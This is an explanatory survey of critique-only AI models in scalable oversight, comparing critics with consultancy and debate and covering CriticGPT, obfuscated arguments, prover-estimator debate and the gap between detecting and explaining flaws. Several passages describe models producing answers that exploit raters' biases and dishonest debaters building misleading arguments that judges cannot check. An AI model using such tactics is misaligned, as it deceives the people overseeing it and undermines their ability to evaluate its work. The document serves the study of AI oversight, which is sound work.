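# AI Critics That Find Flaws Without Offering Answers

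## What a critique-only model is and how it differs from a debater

People now ask AI systems for code, summaries and proofs that they could not have produced themselves, and then have to decide whether to trust the results. AI models have the same problem when they check the work of a stronger model. A critique-only model, one proposed aid, reads a question and another model's answer, then writes down what is wrong with that answer. It does not propose or defend an answer of its own.

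The proposer is the model that produces the answer, and the critic is the model that looks for flaws in it. The judge, a person or a model and usually weaker than both, decides whether the answer is right. Such procedures are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check unaided. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two versions of that goal. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy, and the other is a check at the time of use that catches the model's false statements. A critic could serve either purpose, since the judge's verdict can be used in training or to decide whether to use the answer.

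### How human ratings become a training signal

Training depends on judgment most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to the same request, and paid raters compare them. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds of trial and error so that its responses score higher.

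This works because people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). But the method also passes on the raters' mistakes. If raters routinely approve code with a certain hidden bug, the reward model will score such code highly, and further training will produce more of it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) warns that a model could learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for trainers to spot.

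### The critique-only protocol and its neighbours

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built, takes a question and an answer as input and returns a written critique that points out errors in the answer. A critique can contain several comments, each attached to a quoted passage from the answer.

A critique-only protocol adds a judge. Given a question *q*, the proposer writes an answer *a*. The critic reads both and writes a critique *c*. The judge reads *q*, *a* and *c* and decides whether *a* is right. Nobody offers a second answer, and the proposer cannot reply. The table shows this protocol alongside the procedures researchers most often compare it with.

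| Procedure | Who speaks to the judge | Who must hold a position | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | Nobody; the judge sees only the question and the answer | Nobody | Whether the answer is right |
| Consultancy | One model, unopposed | The consultant, for an answer it receives or (in "open" consultancy) chooses | Whether to accept the consultant's answer |
| Critique-only protocol | The critic, once | Nobody, after the critique | Whether the proposer's answer is right |
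| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer and the critic, with or without further replies | The proposer, for its answer; the critic, for its agreement or disagreement | Whether the proposer's answer is right |
| Two-answer debate | Two models | Each, for its own answer | Which of the two answers is right |

Papers do not use these names consistently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use "openings-only consultancy" for a condition in which the judge sees the proposer's answer but no argument for it, which the table calls unaided judgment. In their "openings-only debate", the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first statement, so it is effectively a critique-only protocol.

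An example from the CriticGPT work shows what changes from row to row. A user had asked for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. The original solution created a new empty list *n* times. A contractor then put in a bug on purpose, to give the critic something to find:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The multiplication makes one list and *n* references to it. Calling the function with *n* = 3 and printing the result shows three empty lists, as the user asked. But appending 1 to the first list makes a 1 appear in all three, because they are the same object.

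An unaided judge has only the request and these two lines. An experienced Python programmer may recognise the trap, but someone who tests the function by printing its output will approve it.

In consultancy, a model argues that the function works. It can truthfully point out that the function is short and returns *n* empty lists, and no opponent brings up what happens when someone fills one of them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) lets the judge question the consultant, but the judge has to know what to ask. The paper assigns the consultant the correct and the incorrect answer equally often, to imitate the worst case for human feedback, where raters cannot tell the two apart. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) instead lets the model choose what to argue for. A consultant assigned to praise code it would otherwise reject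 is a weak baseline for debate, so Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy.

Under the critique-only protocol, the judge reads the function and one comment. The contractor who planted the bug also wrote an example of a good comment, explaining that the code creates multiple references to the same list, so an edit to one shows up in all. The judge can confirm this with one line of code. The comment does not mention the working version, and the judge can reject the buggy function without it.

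In proposer-critic debate, the proposer can answer the critic. It might reply that the user asked for a list of *n* lists and that the function returns one. The critic might respond that anyone who asks for *n* lists expects to fill them separately. The judge still rules only on this function. The exchange gives the judge some evidence of how well the objection stands up to a reply, but it also lets the proposer try to talk the judge out of a true objection. McAleese and colleagues list the lack of such exchanges among the limits of their method, and warn that a single critique may be substantially weaker than consultancy or debate, where a model can explain a problem to the judge over several steps.

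In two-answer debate, one model defends the multiplication and the other defends the version that builds a new list each time. The shared-list bug will probably come up, since it helps the second debater's case. But the judge now picks a winner even if both functions are broken, whereas a critic can reject an answer when nobody has a good one. Kenton and colleagues ensure that one side is right by turning multiple-choice questions into pairs of one correct and one incorrect option. Outside such datasets, both debaters can be wrong. This was possible in a February 2026 report by Elasky and Nakasako, who let debaters take any position they liked on coding and reasoning tasks.

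### Cases that test the definition

Critiques often include a fix. In another CriticGPT example, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the directory `/safedir`. The submitted code checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flags this as insecure because a user could give another directory a similar name (`/safedir_old` would pass the check) or use a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. It then recommends using a different function, `os.path.commonpath`, or "a more robust method".

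This is still a critique, because the judge rules on the submitted code and not on the recommendation. Applied to the same two paths, the recommended function catches the similar directory name but does not follow symbolic links, so it fixes only half of the problem. That gap would count against the side proposing the function in a two-answer debate, but it does not weaken the objection here, because the submitted code is insecure either way.

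The case is harder when a critique states the right answer, because the critic has then in effect answered the question, or the part of it that went wrong. Saunders and colleagues gave their models several artificial tasks with a fixed format for critiques. In one task, the proposer answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a typical critique reads "Answer to question 2 should be A". In another, the proposer adds two six-digit numbers, and the critique must identify a wrong digit and give its correct value. For 505579 + 900050, the proposer offers 1505629, and the critique changes the second digit to 4, which gives the judge the correct sum.

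In their logic task, at the opposite extreme, the proposer must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a formula is true, and a critique names one clause that is false. Anyone can check that clause quickly, but it gives almost no help in finding an assignment that works. Both tasks fit the definition, since the critic never has to defend a full rival answer before the judge. But success at the multiple-choice task is weak evidence that models can find flaws in answers they could not have corrected, because in that task knowing the flaw is nearly the same as knowing the correction.

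The difference between a critic and a debater also depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose a question has exactly two options and the judge knows that one of them is right. If a critique lowers the judge's confidence in option A from 70% to 20%, confidence in option B rises from 30% to 80%, even though nobody has argued for B. Criticising A is then effectively arguing for B, and the critique-only protocol becomes a two-answer debate with one side missing. The question of whether the list function is right also has two possible replies, yes and no, but "no" does not endorse any particular alternative, because countless other functions remain possible. The distinction between critic and debater is therefore clearest on open-ended tasks, and experiments on two-option questions, like those of Kenton and colleagues, provide little evidence about it.

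Critics also differ in whether they may approve of an answer. Saunders and colleagues make their model write a critique even when the answer is perfect, and use separate scores to decide whether to ask for one and whether to keep it. The critic in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* has a purely hostile aim. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in answer *a* after reading critique *c*, the critic looks for the *c* that makes *J* as low as possible, and the proposer looks for the *a* that keeps *J* highest against that worst critique:

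max over *a* of ( min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*) )

A critic that has to object can respond to the correct version of the list function only with a false alarm (a flaw that is not there) or a nitpick (a true point too small to matter). The CriticGPT paper gives an example of a nitpick, a complaint that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. Because such a critic objects every time, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and the critique is useful only if the judge can evaluate its content.

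In Elasky and colleagues' setup, the critic first declares whether it agrees with the proposer. Under the instructions for their programming tasks, both sides can win if the solution is correct and the critic endorses it, and the critic loses if it disputes a solution that the judge finds correct, so the declaration itself carries information. The critic must also keep to its declared position, because participants may not change position during the debate.

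One of their published transcripts shows the problem. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. After declaring agreement, the critic worked out in its reasoning before a later speech that no tree exists for *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, since the smallest possible sum is 3. It also noted that the proposer's code might accept this input anyway, which it does. Still in its reasoning, the critic cited the rule against changing position, and in the speech that followed it called the solution fundamentally correct. It had no answer of its own to defend, but it defended its earlier verdict much as a debater would. A critic that speaks only once never faces this pressure, though it can still be wrong.

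Elasky and colleagues conclude from their transcripts that critics should be free to agree. They think this matters most for code, where an invented counterexample can look persuasive to a judge that does not run the program.

### Discriminators and revisers

Two other kinds of model take the same input as a critic and are easy to confuse with it. The first, a discriminator, reads a question and an answer and returns only a verdict. Saunders and colleagues have it say "yes" or "no" to whether the answer contains any flaw. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the list function, a good discriminator might return 0.95. A judge can act on that score only if they trust the discriminator, because it doesn't identify a flaw they could check.

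A reviser returns a new answer, either directly or in response to a critique. One summarisation example in the same paper shows every stage. A model had to describe a story's setting and wrote that it took place in a medieval kingdom. The discriminator classified the answer as flawed. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer placed the medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft.

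A single model can do all of this, and Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on the tasks jointly. But the judge receives something quite different in each case. A judge who gets the revised list function without comment has two functions that both print three empty lists, and no indication of why one should replace the other. McAleese and colleagues distinguish work on self-correction, which uses critiques to improve the model's final output, from scalable oversight, which uses them to help a judge assess an output correctly.

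## The argument that finding flaws is enough

Someone who could not have drafted a contract can often see that two of its clauses contradict each other, once a lawyer points to them. The case for critics generalises from experiences like this one. It has four premises:

1. Every wrong answer has a flaw that someone could state in words.
2. A capable critic can find that flaw.
3. The judge can check a stated flaw more easily than find it.
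4. The judge can reject critiques that are false.

If all four always hold, the judge accepts an objection to every wrong answer and to no right answer, so every answer that survives is right. If they hold only some of the time, how much more the judge can trust a surviving answer depends on how often they hold. Suppose 30% of a proposer's answers are wrong, the critic gets 80% of those rejected, and the judge also accepts false objections to 10% of the right answers. About 9% of the surviving answers are then wrong. If the critic gets only 20% of the wrong answers rejected, the figure is 28%, so the judge learns almost nothing from the lack of a convincing objection.

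*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them argue before a human. The proposal relies on a similar claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving, Christiano and Amodei say that whether this holds is an empirical question, and that the answer may vary by setting.

One example from Saunders and colleagues, a common security vulnerability that no human has noticed yet, supports the premise about checking. A discriminator cannot learn to detect the vulnerability from human labels, because the raters would mark the vulnerable code as safe. But a critic might describe the vulnerability, and a human could then confirm it from the description.

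### Critiques and the polynomial hierarchy

Irving and colleagues compare the levels of help available to a judge with the classes of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *H* reads a text and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). They assume the models have unlimited computing power, so the only limit on training is what *H* can evaluate.

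Without help, the judge answers the question *q* by computing *H*(*q*). The yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm can answer make up the class P. In machine learning, this corresponds to training a model on human demonstrations, which teaches it to do what people can already do.

With a proposer, the judge only has to check an answer *x*:

∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1

In words, there is an *x* that the judge accepts. Questions of this form make up the class NP. Many people can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved themselves, and reinforcement learning from human ratings also relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one.

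Some answers are too hard to check even when they are complete. A critic adds a second move:

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The problems in Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, have the form "Is there an answer *x* that the judge accepts whatever critique *y* the critic writes?" Each level of the hierarchy adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every". Saunders and colleagues describe the typical problem at this level as whether an answer exists to which there is no recognisable critique. The human only has to recognise a good critique when one appears.

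The four premises are the conditions under which this formula picks out the right answers. For a wrong *x*, some critique *y* must exist that makes *H* return 0, and the critic must find it. For a right *x*, *H* must return 1 for every possible *y*, however misleading. The max–min formula from Arcadia Alignment is a graded version of the same condition, with the judge's confidence in place of a yes or no.

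An answer followed by a critique counts as a two-step debate because the answer is also a move. The proposer chooses the answer *x* to get it accepted, and the critic then chooses the critique *y* to prevent that.

Saunders and colleagues distinguish two ways to use such an exchange in training. In a simple version of two-step debate, the human judges the critique, and the answer counts as good if and only if the critique is unhelpful. In two-step recursive reward modelling, the human judges the answer, as in the critique-only protocol. Both reach the second level, but the debate version depends more heavily on telling serious critiques from nitpicks. In an early trial on summaries, where a model scored the critiques instead of a human, the debate version never picked honest summaries over misleading ones as accurately as a discriminator did.

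| Moves | Condition | Class | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P | Answer the question |
| Answer | ∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Check an answer |
| Answer, critique | ∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Check a critique |
| Answer, critique, reply | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Σ₃P | Check a critique of a critique |
| A number of moves that grows polynomially with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … | PSPACE | Check the last move |

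Saunders and colleagues put iterative refinement on the bottom level of this ladder, with imitation, because a model that learns from people's improved versions of its answers still depends on people to write good answers. They add that refinement could be powerful where the model's computation, rather than the human's, is the bottleneck.

The table makes critics look very powerful because it assumes perfect players. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that if the model plays optimally, its answer is correct, but the human could not necessarily verify it. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

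### A false clause and a smaller circuit

How much a critic has to know depends on what the answer claims. The logic task that Saunders and colleagues gave their models is 3-SAT, in which every clause of a formula has three terms and at least one of them must be true. Take this small formula:

(*a* or not *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or *d*) and (*b* or not *c* or not *d*)

The proposer offers *a* = true and *b* = *c* = *d* = false. The critic replies that the second clause is false. The judge checks that the clause's three terms, "not *a*", *b* and *d*, are all false, and rejects the assignment. The critic did not need a working assignment. In a formula this small, the answer is easy to repair by making *d* true, but in a formula with thousands of clauses, a change that repairs one may break several others.

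The critic saves the judge labour here, since with a million clauses the judge reads three terms instead of three million. By the standards of complexity theory it adds nothing, because the judge could have checked every clause in polynomial time.

Now suppose the task is to design the smallest possible circuit of two-input logic gates for some function. The proposer submits

(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)

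which uses three gates, and claims that no smaller circuit does the same job. No gate is faulty, and the circuit gives the right output for every input. The flaw is that a smaller circuit exists:

*a* AND (*b* OR *c*)

The critic's circuit has two gates, and the judge can compare it with the proposer's on all eight combinations of inputs. Unless the critic can give a general proof that a smaller circuit must exist, it can refute the claim only by producing one, so it has to do the proposer's job better than the proposer did. Its task is still easier in one respect, because it does not have to show that its own circuit is the smallest possible.

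To refute a claim that something is the best, cheapest or fastest, a critic usually has to offer a better alternative. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the user should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and the answer has no visible defect until Bob says Bali. By contrast, a critic can reject a claim like "this assignment works" without having a better answer. Many practical requests involve both kinds of claim. A critic can show that a program fails on one input without writing a program, but to show that it is needlessly slow, it may have to write a faster one.

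### What further steps add

The judge in the circuit example could reject a false critique because three inputs have only eight combinations to check. With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a critic could submit a smaller circuit that gives the wrong output for one of them, and the judge would have no practical way to notice. In a third step, the proposer can name that combination, and the judge can check it quickly.

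In theory, the main benefit of a rebuttal is that it exposes flaws in a critique that the judge would miss. An answer and a critique are enough if the judge can reject false critiques alone. But if critiques can have hidden flaws, someone has to point those out, and then the flaws in the rebuttals. In the vacation debate, Alice argues that Bali is out because the user's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any one of these moves might have been sure of the wrong destination. Whether rebuttals help actual judges is an empirical question.

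A long debate can also let a judge check a huge argument by following one path through it. Irving and colleagues use the number of primes below 2ⁿ as an example. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which one. Alice splits that half again, and after about *n* rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For *n* = 1,000, the judge does some arithmetic and one test instead of examining 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers.

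But Bob has to know at every round which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe what can happen without that assumption. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, and a few bad steps make the argument invalid. But the argument is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the bad steps are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

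Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- It has no prime factor above *X*.
- Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two lines is false, but the honest debater can't always tell which. If it could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor. So it has to say "one of these is wrong, and I don't know which". The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works, so the judge sees two long arguments with the same objection to each.

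Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. The judge could learn that mistakes in the proof of the primality test are easier to find than factors, and treat a failure to find mistakes as evidence that the proof is correct. They worry more about their physics cases. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

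Barnes and Christiano's recipe for a misleading argument is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Honest arguments did not look very different. Two honest argument trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half filled in, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in individual claims to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano's examples show that the problem occurs with human debaters, but they do not report how often the tactic fooled judges.

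Spot checks are little help. If one step in 10,000 is wrong and the judge checks 100 at random, the chance of finding the error is 1%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness. This restricts debate to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full and excludes most levels of complexity up to PSPACE.

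The premise that a capable critic can find the flaw is therefore the weakest of the four for long arguments. But a critic that is allowed to attack the answer itself doesn't always need to find the flaw in the argument. If a program gives the wrong output for some input, the critic can report that input without knowing which line causes the error. Likewise, if the answer is "RSA-2048 is prime", the critic can show the judge a failed primality test without naming a factor. Obfuscation is a threat when there is no such independent evidence of an error, or when the judge has no reason to trust it.

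The argument also assumes that a critic can put the flaw into words, which may not always be true. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in something even when they could not write a step-by-step argument for it that a layperson could follow, because their confidence comes from experience. An expert critic may likewise recognize a flaw without being able to explain it, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could detect flaws they did not put into words.

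### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to make the proposer supply an argument in which a critic with limited computing power can find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) does this with protocols in which the honest side always has a winning strategy that takes a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. An earlier version (2023) states this as a zero-sum game in which the side arguing for the correct answer earns more on average even with limited computing time, which is the incentive that training needs.

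The debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that humans can judge, which can make it very long. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impossible in practice. The human-readable version of a computation can be far too long to write down even if it is only polynomially longer than the AI's own version. Debaters can avoid writing out the full argument by following only one path through it, but this brings the obfuscation problem back.

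### Doubt in place of a located flaw

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to keep the short path without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The prover plays the proposer's part. The estimator sits in the critic's seat, but it only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The procedure runs as follows:

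1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover gains points if the new probabilities show an error in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they show the opposite.
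5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats from step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover gives a ten-step argument in which exactly one step is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can say just that: one of the ten is false, and each is equally likely to be the one. Every step then gets a probability of 90% while the conclusion gets 0%, and the two figures are consistent. If the prover picks a step, says that 90% is too low and sends it straight to the human, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time:

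0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Calling the estimate too high also earns zero on average. To earn more, the prover would have to locate the error, and obfuscation works only because the prover can't locate it.

However, the estimator can give the same output for a correct ten-step proof. An honest prover can then gain only 0.1 on any step, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the ten-step proof, an error rate of 0.1 per step can make the conclusion wrong with certainty, so ρ is 10.

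Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those have to be overturned before the majority disappears, and ρ is 4.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so when a lying estimator is caught, the prover gains more than it lost earlier. With *d* levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Training takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful signal, compared with *q*^*d* if the opponent picks at random among *q* subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims and four levels, that is 256 debates instead of 10,000 when ρ is 4, but there is no saving when ρ is 10.

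The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even when an argument is unstable. If a correct argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. The protocol is therefore safer in this respect than ordinary recursive debate, but less useful for problems where one small mistake ruins the conclusion, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and reserve the protocol for fuzzier evidence.

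Several other conditions matter in practice:

- The prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises. Without this condition on honest provers, the guarantee in their favour fails.
- The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so *q* has to stay small.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way.
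- The two models need similar knowledge. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the work, Irving writes that the result needs some assurance that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could steer the argument into areas that the estimator cannot assess.

Beth Barnes praised the mathematics in the same comments but said that the protocol does not solve the original examples. She had posed the problem as how to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects every fragile argument does not do that. Her objection seems right, and the 2026 revision claims only to mitigate the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

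Based on the theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving critics unequal roles like those in proposer-critic debate, with the critic also judging how plausible the evidence is, and asking for explicit probabilities. A critic that can say "I can't find the error, but I doubt this whole module" gives the judge useful information that a critic limited to specific flaws would have to leave out.

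The first attempt to train the protocol with language models failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, started with a prover and an estimator of one billion parameters each and had them debate reading-comprehension questions, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

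In a sample transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but this explanation is hard to test well with models that cannot break a question into relevant parts. The researchers also did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results do not refute the theory.

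### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

The table of moves implies that a judge who cannot assess a critique might still be able to assess a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. At the first stage, participants answered the questions. At the second, a participant read two other people's responses to a question, wrote a comparison and chose an answer. At the third, a participant read two of these comparisons along with the original responses, and again chose an answer.

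Wen and colleagues call the second stage a critique and the third a critique of a critique, but both stages end with an answer to the question, which the critique-only protocol does not require.

Accuracy rose at every stage in all five subjects. But people at later stages could draw on more work by others, so the study also reports majority votes that use about as much total effort as the third stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

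| Subject | One response | Vote among responses | One critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

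One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so the third stage beats the best vote by less than three questions in mathematics, by about one in figure reasoning, and by one or none elsewhere. Most of the improvement comes simply from seeing other people's work. The average time fell in Chinese reading, from 17.8 minutes for a response to 10.3 for a critique of critiques, but rose in mathematics, from 14.6 to 15.5.

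Wen and colleagues tried a fourth stage in two subjects. It reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes with matching effort. These results are consistent with judging getting easier at each level, but the samples are too small to establish that it does.

The experiment with AI-written material is closer to the situation critics are meant for, because the AI was better at the tasks than the participants. On hard mathematics questions, participants alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. Participants scored 68.8% when they compared two of the model's responses and 70.3% when they compared two of its critiques. Their accuracy fell to 65.6% when they compared critiques of those critiques.

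That last level lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model size. People always did much better with the first comparison than working alone, and they beat the model's own responses by 1.6 to 7 points. Further levels gave no steady gain.

Wen and colleagues found that when models filled every role, critiques and critiques of critiques mostly struggled to beat the original responses. They saw gains on questions that a model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time. On the MATH benchmark, for example, Qwen2.5-14B went from 31.7% for responses to 35.9% after three levels of critique. However, choosing questions by their low scores tends to inflate later scores.

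A breakdown by input suggests why the gains were so small. When one of the two responses was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 55.5% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B 42.3%. When both responses were wrong, Qwen reached the right answer 1.1% of the time, and Gemma 13.6%. Both are small models from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The models also had to choose an answer, so they got no credit for recognising that both responses were wrong, which is where a critic should be most useful.

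## Knowing an answer is wrong and saying why

The case for critics depends on the assumption that a model able to detect a flaw can also describe it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing how well the same model wrote answers, told good answers from bad ones, and wrote critiques. The model was trained on these tasks together, so any information about a flaw that it could use to judge an answer should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

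### Three scores on one scale

A rate of correct verdicts can't be compared directly with a rate of helpful critiques. The method therefore uses verdicts and critiques separately to choose among *N* answers to the same question (best-of-N), and measures how good the chosen answers are.

- *G*, for generator, is the average quality of a single answer, with no selection.
- *D*, for discriminator, is the average quality of the answer that the model's own verdicts rate as least likely to be flawed.
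- *C*, for critique, is the average quality after the model critiques every answer, a human rates how severe each critique is, and the answer with the least severe critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the least severe kind.

The main results use *N* = 2. Each gap is named after two of the scores and equals the second minus the first, so the CD gap is *D* − *C*.

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time and it writes two independent answers to each question. Both are right in 36% of pairs and both are wrong in 16%. Selection matters only in the other 48%, where one answer is right and one is wrong. Choosing at random gets half of those, which brings the total back to 60%. A perfect discriminator gets all of them and reaches 84%:

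1 − 0.4² = 0.84

If selection by critiques reaches 74%, it must have picked the right answer in 38 of the 48 mixed pairs per hundred, or 79%.

| Gap | Formula | In the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | *D* − *G* | 84 − 60 = 24 points | How much the model's verdicts can improve its answers |
| GC | *C* − *G* | 74 − 60 = 14 points | How much its critiques, once checked, can improve its answers |
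| CD | *D* − *C* | 84 − 74 = 10 points | How far selection by critiques falls short of selection by verdicts |

Saunders and colleagues also measured quality as a win rate, meaning how often people prefer the selected answer to an ordinary one from the same model. *G* is then always 50%. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the win rate is

(1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy of *G*) / 2

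which halves every gap, to 12, 7 and 5 points in the example. If people could always rank one answer above the other, a perfect choice among *N* would reach 1 − 1/(2*N*), or 75% for two answers.

Comparing answers to the same question also ensures that a discriminator gets no credit for learning only which questions are hard. That would help it judge a collection of answers to different questions, since hard questions get more wrong answers, but it would not help it choose between two answers to the same question, so its *D* would equal *G*.

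### Why the gap between verdicts and critiques matters most

The GD gap is useful only to someone who trusts the discriminator's verdicts, and a judge often has no grounds for that trust. The CD gap concerns explanations, which such a judge can use. If the CD gap were zero because the model could explain what was wrong with every bad answer it detects, a person could see for themselves why each one was bad, including answers written to mislead.

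One objection is that a developer with a good discriminator should train against its verdicts and skip the explanations. Saunders and colleagues accept that this may work better today where the truth is available. They worry about tasks whose outcomes are expensive or slow to observe, because developers would be tempted to substitute a proxy for the truth and would have little insight into how the resulting system behaves on new cases.

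A negative GC gap would be a more basic failure. The model could write some good answers, but its critiques could not explain why its other answers were worse. Training on judgments made with those critiques would do little to discourage the worse answers. Saunders and colleagues call this part of their discussion highly speculative and did not train any model that way.

### What the 2022 measurements found

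The experiments tested five pretrained models of different capability on summaries and on artificial tasks with known answers. *D* and *C* both beat *G*, except where a model could not do the task at all. The critiques therefore contained information about quality, and in the same project they also helped human labelers notice flaws in summaries.

The CD gap was positive on summaries and the 3-SAT logic task, meaning that choosing answers by the model's verdicts worked better than choosing them by its critiques. It was negative on addition, reading comprehension and, according to the paper's appendix, alphabetizing words.

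On summaries, the gap between knowing an answer is wrong and saying why stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. As models got larger, it may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks and grown on reading comprehension. OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concludes that the models were aware of some problems they "can't or don't articulate".

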